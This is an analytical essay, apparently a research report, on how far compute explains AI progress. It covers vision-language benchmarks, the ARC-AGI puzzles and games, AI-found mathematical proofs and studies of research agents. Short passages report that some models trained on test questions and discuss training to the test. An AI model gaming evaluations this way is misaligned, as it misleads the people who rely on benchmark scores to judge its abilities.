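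To find out why a scaling curve is flat, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the curve changes, because they can't identify the cause from the curve alone.

| What changed | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the data | Object combinations (Kang and colleagues) | Wrong videos fell from 67% to 10% |
| Training objective | Rewards for Newtonian motion (*What about gravity in video generation?*) | Extrapolation improved |
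| Training objective | Learning without labels (Gokce and Schrimpf) | Match to recordings still levelled off |
| Structure of the network | Motion arithmetic and compact positions (Li and colleagues) | Gap to unfamiliar conditions shrank 24-fold |
| Order of generation | Bouncing balls (Diaz Chao and colleagues) | Errors stopped growing with length |
| Who takes the test | Attacked images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | People scored close to the same limit |

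Even a clear result can be interpreted in more than one way, because more data can sometimes make up for a missing concept. Kang's models would presumably handle fast balls if the training videos included them, but each new range of speeds would need its own data, whereas Li's motion arithmetic works at any speed. If six independent properties, such as speed, mass and friction, each need ten levels, covering every combination takes a million kinds of scene. A missing concept may then look like a shortage of data too large for anyone to fill.

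It is also unclear whether video can ever supply enough of the right data. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models can learn how an environment works from passive video or must act in it and see what happens. An experimenter could test this by training two identical models on the same number of videos from one simulator and letting only one model choose which objects to push.

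A more decisive experiment would combine the changes in one simulator. Researchers would train eight versions of a model, covering every combination of narrow or wide training conditions, with or without physical rewards, and with or without built-in motion arithmetic. They would train each version over at least a thousandfold range of compute, much wider than Kang's, and test it on conditions outside even the wide range, so that wide training data could not improve results just by making the test familiar. If only the versions with built-in arithmetic improved, the plain method would have lacked a concept. If the rewards alone were enough, the problem would have been the training objective. If wide data alone were enough, the model would have needed more variety to find the rule. If the plain version trained on narrow data also began to improve with the most compute, the plateau would have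 been only a temporary slowdown.

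## Tests of released models on visual tasks and unfamiliar puzzles

The experiments on vision and physical motion used models far smaller than the ones companies release. The largest video model that Kang and colleagues trained had 456 million parameters. In July 2026, China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Tests of released models can show whether systems with enormous budgets still fail at tasks people find easy.

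Like the statistical studies, tests of released models usually can't show why one model does better than another, because developers change compute, data and design together. Compared with its predecessor, Kimi K3 has more parameters, a redesigned network and revised training data. Kimi credits the new design, training and data together with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, and gives no separate figure for any of them.

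### Puzzles from children's textbooks

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed that such models did badly on very simple drawings, for example when asked whether two lines cross or two circles overlap, even though they could describe a photograph fluently.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. It has 388 questions of 22 kinds, and the researchers excluded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models in January 2026, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%.

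In one item, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model must say which object goes in which bin. Gemini got the newspaper right but switched lines at a crossing and swapped the other two. In another item, an arrow points at a three-dimensional structure, and the model must pick the picture that shows how it looks from that side. Gemini worked out in words that the columns were 4, 4, 3 and 2 units high and chose the wrong picture because it did not account for which parts hide others.

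| Kind of item | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a curve through crossings | 100% | 83% |
| Matching objects joined by tangled lines | 90% | 32% |
| Finding identical figures | 80% | 27% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 21% |
| Completing a logical pattern | 100% | 68% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the items to 80 children from one school. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because it used only 20 items and one school.

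These scores were out of date within six months. In results Kimi published in July, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. All three could write and run Python programs during the test. In January, Chen and colleagues had already set reasoning effort to the maximum where they could, but they describe no such tool. The later models therefore probably had better tools, in addition to any changes to the models themselves.

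### What the strongest models still get wrong

By September 2026 the best models had reached human level on some visual skills. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) covers six leading models on tasks ranging from recognition to robotics. GPT-6 Astra matched people at two-dimensional spatial reasoning, and all six models did well at recognising things, reading text in pictures and counting objects. The models had more room to improve on purely visual logic puzzles.

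Models appear much worse at counting on other tests. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test that also includes GPT-6 Astra, counting was the weakest ability, and no model got more than 27.5% of the counting items right. In an earlier round with eight models but without GPT-6 Astra, 62% of the counting items were not answered correctly by any model in any of three attempts. The two benchmarks use different pictures, and whether a model can count depends on the picture. It may count six cars in a street reliably and still fail on a crowded or overlapping pattern.

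*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested people and models on counting the parts of each colour in a three-dimensional object. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best model. But the best models beat people at judging whether an object would fit into a container. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model overall in the study, was far from the newest by October 2026, so the 7.2% may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

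*TuringSpace* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the newest models. It tests them on interactive puzzles like the ones websites use to block bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts, or 26%, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, or 41%. Across the models, 57.1% of the failures came from misreading the screenshot and only 7.4% from errors in clicking or dragging. The most common mistake was misjudging depth. Seeing the result of each move did not help much. In one attempt, a model straightened a crooked photograph, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it 3° off.

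Results on clocks are harder to update. When the test ClockBench appeared in 2025, people read 89.1% of its clocks correctly and the best model 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By April 2026 the top score was 50.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some researchers have since begun using newer models to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks in generated images, which suggests confidence in the models but doesn't measure their accuracy.

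### Lost in the encoder, or lost in words?

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. The language part of the model then processes these lists together with the words of the question. The model can miss a visual detail because the encoder lost it or because the language part didn't use it.

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation they call the "verbalization bottleneck", in which models put images into words before reasoning about them and lose whatever words cannot express. Words can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of an edge. Taken literally, the explanation is too strong, because the encoder passes on numbers, not sentences. It fits the written reasoning better. For example, the model that described the columns as 4, 4, 3 and 2 units high had reduced a solid object to four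 numbers.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) similarly distinguishes preserving spatial information from computing with it, and suggests that an encoder may keep detail that later steps fail to use. It cites tests with mazes and maps in which models that read a text description did better than vision-language models given the same information as a picture. So the vision-language models were weaker at extracting the layout from the picture than at reasoning about it.

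If words are the bottleneck, more written reasoning should help little with tasks that are hard to describe. Some results suggest this is so. On a later version of the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% and the reasoning version scored 14.4%. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, and the version that reasons at length scored 11.1%. On BabyVision, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 22.2% against 19.5%. Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,400 puzzles like those in the test. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracing lines, mazes and similar items fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

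Image generators can draw their answers instead of putting them into words, but three available in January 2026 still did poorly. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of the BabyVision items adapted for drawing, and none of the three solved any of the mazes.

Another possible cause is a lack of varied training pictures. IEEE Spectrum (2025) quotes a researcher who studied clock reading and concluded that models need extensive training and testing on varied inputs. Informal tests by synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, suggest that training on more clocks might not be enough by itself. Anthropic's models read a dial almost perfectly when the tip of the pointer touched the label, but very poorly when the pointer stopped short of it, as an hour hand does. This suggests that the models have trouble extending a line accurately, which would also affect how well they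 read pressure gauges and compasses.

### Did bigger models see better?

Chen and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3-VL's reasoning version on BabyVision:

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

A 59-fold increase in model size raised the score by less than eight points. Compute increased much less than size, because the largest model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token. The models come from one developer and one generation, so the comparison is cleaner than most, but it isn't a controlled experiment like those of Gokce and Schrimpf or Kang and colleagues.

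Comparisons between developers give even less support to the idea that scale improves visual performance. Grok 4, despite its huge training run, scored 16.2% on BabyVision, below the largest Qwen model. It came last when ClockBench launched, with 0.7%. It said 63% of the 180 clocks showed impossible times, when only 37 (about 21%) did. Much of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, which may have taught it little about pictures, so these scores are a poor measure of what the same compute could do for vision.

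Giving a model a programming tool has had a clearer effect. With Python, a model can crop and enlarge part of a picture, count pixels of one colour or calculate an angle. Kimi tested the same models with and without this tool on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, and counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

| Model, July 2026 | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
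| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |

Scores roughly doubled with no change to the models' training. The program adds no information to the picture, so at least some of the failures must have come from how the models extracted information from it. Luo and colleagues found something similar with falling boxes, where an agent that wrote programs could measure what video models missed. Running programs also takes extra inference compute, but a model could not have used that compute in the same way without the tool.

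Chen and colleagues had expected progress to require new architectures that keep visual detail throughout the reasoning. Six months later, models that could write code scored close to the adult average. This result weakens their prediction, unless the developers also made such architectural changes without announcing them. Some of the gain may also come from training on similar puzzles, which are easy to collect, as Chen and colleagues' own 1,400 training examples show.

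### A test that practice was meant not to help

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task with enough training data. A high score then reflects how much the system has practised and is weak evidence of how well it would learn something new. Chollet therefore published a set of puzzles, each with its own rule, that require only knowledge nearly everyone has. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists this knowledge as how objects persist, how goals are pursued, simple counting, and basic ideas of shape such as symmetry and connection.

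Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a transformation. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first pair starts with a closed ring of green cells on a black grid, and the cells inside the ring turn yellow. The second pair starts with two green shapes, one closed and one with a gap, and only the inside of the closed shape turns yellow. "Fill every green shape" fits the first pair but not the second. "Colour every black cell that touches green" fits neither, because the cells just outside the ring stay black. "Fill whatever green completely encloses" fits both. The solver then applies this rule to a larger grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

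*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organisation that now runs the tests, describes the aim of the puzzles as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The original set became known as ARC-AGI-1 after a harder second version appeared in 2025.

### From larger models to reasoning models

Larger pretrained models scored only slightly better on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, while training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of dozens. This was strong evidence that training bigger models and asking them for an immediate answer would not be enough to do well on the test at any budget foreseeable at the time.

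However, the models could still use more compute at inference. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method scored about 50% on a public set of puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly, so this way of using extra compute raised its score about tenfold.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute. The extra compute cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.13. Errors therefore fell faster with compute than language models' total loss does, but halving them still takes more than a hundred times the compute. Most of o3's improvement over earlier models came from its method and was already present at the lower compute level.

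Reasoning models that had done well on version 1 at first scored only a few percent on version 2. As late as March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) put language models below 20% on it. Newer models have since scored much higher, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview in which each game had 8 to 10 levels, each introducing new mechanics. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

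| Release in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
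| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The rise from 7.8% to 99.95% in eight weeks comes partly from a change in how the models played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features from the model's developer to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

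| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Each dollar figure is for the whole set of games. All the results in this table come from the same trained model, so training compute and data cannot explain the differences. Changing the harness raised the score more than all the additional thinking ARC Prize tried, and it also made the runs cheaper. In the standard harness, maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that reasons first wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize began reporting results for both harnesses only with GPT-6, so the fairer comparison is probably between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 62.7%.

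People are still much cheaper than GPT-6. Participants in ARC Prize's tests received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to about $18 per completed game. The best GPT-6 run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for roughly 1,000 completed games.

GPT-6 Astra beat people on another measure of efficiency, the number of actions needed to finish a level. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With maximum effort and its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve the games, if at all, by trying far more moves than a person would. GPT-6 Astra instead built a working model of each game from little experience.

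### Compute, method or both?

Progress on ARC-AGI stalled with larger pretrained models, and scores began to rise when models used written reasoning. As in the running-total test, this reasoning let models make use of extra inference compute. A prediction in 2023 that larger pretrained models would not solve these puzzles was correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude that a solution was decades away.

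There is still a strong case that compute explains part of the improvement. Reasoning models start from large pretrained ones, and OpenAI then trained o3 with a great deal of reinforcement learning. A model too small to write a correct program or describe a grid accurately would gain little from thinking for longer. Nobody has published a version of GPT-6 that combines the old method with the new compute budget, or the new method with the old budget, so dividing the credit between method and compute would be guesswork. The scores also fit the range that Mark Xu described in reply to Yudkowsky. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as one model's reasoning time increases, and the next large gain has tended to come with a new model or a new harness.

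### The charge of training to the test

Sceptics have some grounds for suspecting that developers prepared their models for these particular puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on most of version 1's public training puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built static tests become vulnerable to overfitting once training data targets them, and gives this as a reason for switching to interactive games.

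The public puzzles are meant to teach the format, while the scored ones have different rules and are not published, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain scores of 95% on version 2 or 99.9% on version 3. However, a developer could generate thousands of similar puzzles or games and train a model on them, so that it learns the genre as a whole. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 but 2.6% on version 3, which shows that success in one format may carry over very little to the next.

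Models took more than five years to master version 1, at most about 16 months to pass 90% on version 2 and six months to do the same on version 3. This could mean that general ability is rising fast or that developers are getting better at preparing for each new format. Telling the two apart would require testing finished models on a new kind of puzzle before any developer had seen it. Version 3 was such a test for the models of March 2026, which failed it, but not for GPT-6, which came out after the format was public. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 is AGI and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

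### Why one model can master the games and misread a photograph

The model receives ARC games as grids of distinct cells, so it doesn't have to judge curves or angles. GPT-6 Astra's notes described each scene in a kind of algebra, using entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving one of the mechanisms. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that language works well for spatial problems once someone has divided the space into discrete symbols, but is much less reliable for continuous shapes. That would explain why GPT-6 Astra can outplay most people at an unfamiliar game but fail a quarter of the TuringSpace puzzles, even though AI systems of the same period were proving famous conjectures.

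If this explanation is right, a better way to turn pictures into accurate symbols would help more than further improvement in reasoning. Programs that measure the image already do part of this. They work best when the model can identify what to measure, such as the angle of a picture frame. They are less useful for judging depth in a flat screenshot, where distances can't be measured directly in pixels.

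## Using compute to search for new ideas

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that specialists had worked on for decades, and at least one of the proofs uses a construction that no specialist had found. The strongest claim against compute, that it cannot supply conceptual advances, is therefore false for some famous problems in mathematics. People invented convolution, dropout and the Transformer, and whether compute can supply similar advances in perception and simulation depends largely on how much computation it takes to tell good ideas from bad ones.

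### How a search with a checker works

A search of this kind repeats three steps:

1. Many AI agents, or many attempts by one model, propose solutions or parts of solutions.
2. A checker rejects the wrong ones.
3. The pieces that survive go into the next round of prompts, so later attempts can build on them.

The strictest checker in mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can verify every step. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a correct proof, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 5,000 attempts have a chance of over 99%. Without a checker, nobody knows which proof is correct, and an attempt picked at random is still correct only one time in a thousand.

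Building on partial results that pass a check can save even more compute. Suppose a proof has ten steps and an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion. If a checker can confirm each step before the search moves on, each step takes about ten attempts and the whole proof about 100. Real proofs rarely divide so neatly, because the hard part is often knowing which steps to aim for.

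Much of the checking happens before Lean is used. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the reasoning OpenAI has published shows the model spending much of its effort verifying its own work. Lean verifies only the statement someone gives it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people must still confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem.

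### The Navier–Stokes proof

One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts smooth always stays smooth. The official wording accepts either a proof or a counterexample. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives a counterexample in which a smooth outside force pushes a fluid initially at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches, and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

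The search began on 1 September 2026 and at first covered all the open Millennium problems, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents worked on the easier Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a breakdown in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Writing and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours.

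Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, a total of about a century of agent time. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens written on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

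The search probably took far less compute than training the model did. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it uses a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, about 1/2,000 of Grok 4's training compute. This estimate leaves out the compute for processing the text the agents read, but even ten times as much would be a small fraction of what a leading training run uses.

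Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the main line of attack. They had spent several years combining infinitely many well-behaved flows into a cascade that breaks down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents found a cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In this case, compute supplied a missing step that the two mathematicians had been unable to find.

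Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken the same approach. By August they had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI started its search after hearing rumours of their work, and Buckmaster has questioned whether drafts the pair entered into Codex reached OpenAI's model. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, Live Science reported. A model trained on those drafts would have started much closer to the solution, so the search would deserve less credit.

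### Results from a single prompt

A month later OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt rather than from a swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total was about 32 hours per family, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had left open.

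The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain mistakes. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi.

One of the new results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. The conjecture is that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can.

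The proof shows how far better methods can go on many practical problems. Suppose we want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Because the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. A program may still do better than 87.8% on the networks people use in practice.

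Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported this in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Her judgement is strong evidence against the view that compute can only fill gaps in human plans.

Other AI proofs apply known ideas to new problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used existing tools from number theory to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin calculated that the new arrangement gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Even this small a gain matters because the conjecture implied that virtually none was possible. In a conceptual advance, the result matters far more than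 whether the parts of the idea are new.

### A better exponent, and a limit on better exponents

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

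Later work reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Alman and Li (2026) note that the only known lower limit was 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and that many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it proved that no exact method can have a lower exponent.

Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the proof by contradiction behind the lower limit. The proof starts with networks that sort a list and compare neighbouring entries to see whether any value appears twice. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks, each working on its own list, into a single network smaller than an established limit for the task allows. Aaronson was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by a proof of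 any limit above 2.

The limit also restricts how much computation future ideas can save. Any exact method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, that is 500 million, while the textbook method takes a trillion. So no exact method can cut the multiplications at that size by more than a factor of 2,000, which hardware growth of 49% a year would match in about 19 years. Methods that accept approximate answers could save more.

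Nobody is close to achieving that saving in practice. The new method is not yet faster, and constant factors can outweigh a better exponent at every size people use. But it does show that a search can find an idea whose advantage grows with the size of the problem, as the Transformer's did. An earlier search, by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in 2025, gave a much smaller gain. It reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers from 49 to 48, which lowers Strassen's exponent only from 2.81 to about 2.79.

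### Agents that kept their first strategy

AI agents have done worse at choosing a direction for AI research. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a language model through further training. On average, the agents improved the model on all seven tests. But only 74 of 3,557 moves from one training experiment to the next (2.1%) changed the training method, the source of data or the order of stages. The rest adjusted details such as the learning rate.

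The initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of the model's parameters, while Codex CLI usually trained only a small number of them.

To find out what the agents lacked, the researchers gave Claude Code a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With this help, Claude Code closed 75% of the gap between the original model and its developer's finished version, compared with 49% without it. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details but none of the 21 about strategy. On the hardest test, a set of competition mathematics problems, it used about 14 million extra tokens and got one more answer right, which could have been luck.

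A single human instruction achieved more. The researchers copied runs partway through and told the agent in each copy to switch to a particular alternative strategy. The copies beat the originals on all three tests, by up to 17 percentage points. When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers chose the alternative strategy and when to switch to it, so a better strategy was available, but switching may not usually improve results. They repeated each setting only three times, with one small base model. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, were left out because their results varied too much or because they trained on the test questions. The time limit may also have made the agent more cautious. The average run contained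 fewer than four training experiments, so trying a new strategy would have taken up much of the available time.

### Extra attempts at hard questions

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from extra inference compute in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and counted a question as hard if the model got it right in fewer than 5 of 20 attempts. They then averaged the results of several methods that each used 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer.

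| Questions | Right with a single answer | Right with 15–20× compute | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

Extra compute doubled the model's accuracy on hard questions, the largest gain in percentage points. But the model still got more than four fifths of those questions wrong, and extra compute removed a larger share of the errors on easy questions.

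How the model used the compute also mattered. Across all the questions, a single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Taking a vote among ten independent answers raised this to 68.7%, and adding more votes hardly helped. The best method, in which several copies of the model propose answers and other copies combine them in stages, reached 71.4%. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer made it less accurate than answering once.

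### Why both results can hold

The agents in Lim and colleagues' study used most of their extra compute to improve a plan they had already chosen, much like a model that rewrites its own answer. The methods that helped in the other study instead generated several separate answers and then compared them.

The model could also answer the hard questions some of the time. If it had an 8.4% chance of answering each hard question correctly on each attempt, 20 independent attempts would include at least one right answer 83% of the time. The real share must be lower, since the model may never solve some questions, but 83% is far above the measured 17.4%. With no checker to identify the right answer, the methods had to rely on votes and the model's own judgement. More compute helps much less when the model almost never produces the idea that would work.

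Running an agent many times from scratch could partly make up for how rarely it changes strategy within a run. Codex CLI began with the same training method in 89.5% of runs, so 20 separate runs would include at least one other method about 89% of the time. At the average switching rate, a single run of four experiments would change strategy only about 6% of the time. Test scores could then identify the best of the separate runs, although a different method may not be better.

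OpenAI's researchers did something similar for Navier–Stokes by giving groups different versions of the problem, encouraging different approaches and passing results between the groups. They also abandoned less promising work, which the agents in the training study did not do. But most of the October results needed no such management, so stronger models may depend less on people to keep a search varied.

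*Long-Horizon Scaling* reports both patterns in the same set of long research and engineering tasks. Between the first and last measured periods, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% to 48%. A rule that stopped unpromising runs saved about a third of the running time while lowering scores by only 2% to 3%. The saved compute could be used to start new runs from scratch, though the paper does not test this.

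### What it costs to check an idea

Once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it without new facts about the world, but testing a new idea for a vision model requires a training run, sometimes a large one. Allen-Zhu's largest tests of Canon layers cost about $100,000 each. The Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars, and its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. The same money would pay for only a few dozen tests of that size.

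In simulation, the ease of testing new ideas varies more. Researchers can score a new weather model against decades of records, and a simulator of bouncing balls supplies the right answer to every test with almost no computation. In brain simulation, a search would find many models that fit the data, but researchers lack the measurements to tell which one is right.

Test scores are also easier to cheat than Lean. Some models, for example, trained on the test questions. Tests also make errors when nobody cheats. Suppose that one idea in a thousand is good, and that a test passes every good idea and one bad idea in a hundred. Then only about 9% of the ideas that pass are good. Extra compute produces more candidates, but it does not raise that percentage unless some of it is used to improve the tests.

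Defector's opinion piece *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that AI will transform deductive fields first, because other fields need experiments to decide between theories. It cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence, since the Navier–Stokes search used over 300 times as many tokens. The point about experiments is stronger, because two theories can both be free of mistakes and still contradict each other about the world.

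Forethought is more optimistic. Its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers working inside a data centre could find a method that learns from as few examples as people need. Such a method would probably work on real tasks too, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. The Transformer, for example, came from work on text but also handles sound and images. If this is right, a search could find the missing idea for perception using problems that are easy to check, and people would need real-world data only to apply it.

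Forethought itself raises two difficulties that weaken the argument. Some methods show their advantage only in large training runs, so a shortage of compute could stop the search from speeding up. Current models are also good at working with the Transformer because people have written so much about it. A model that invents a replacement will have no such literature to learn from, and may be worse at using the new design. Forethought expects this second problem to delay progress but not stop it.

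*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. The mathematical proofs fit their description. The training agents complicate it, because they had a verifiable goal, with a score for every experiment, but could run few tests of how to reach it. The resources needed for a check may therefore matter as much as whether a check exists.

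### Solving a problem and understanding it

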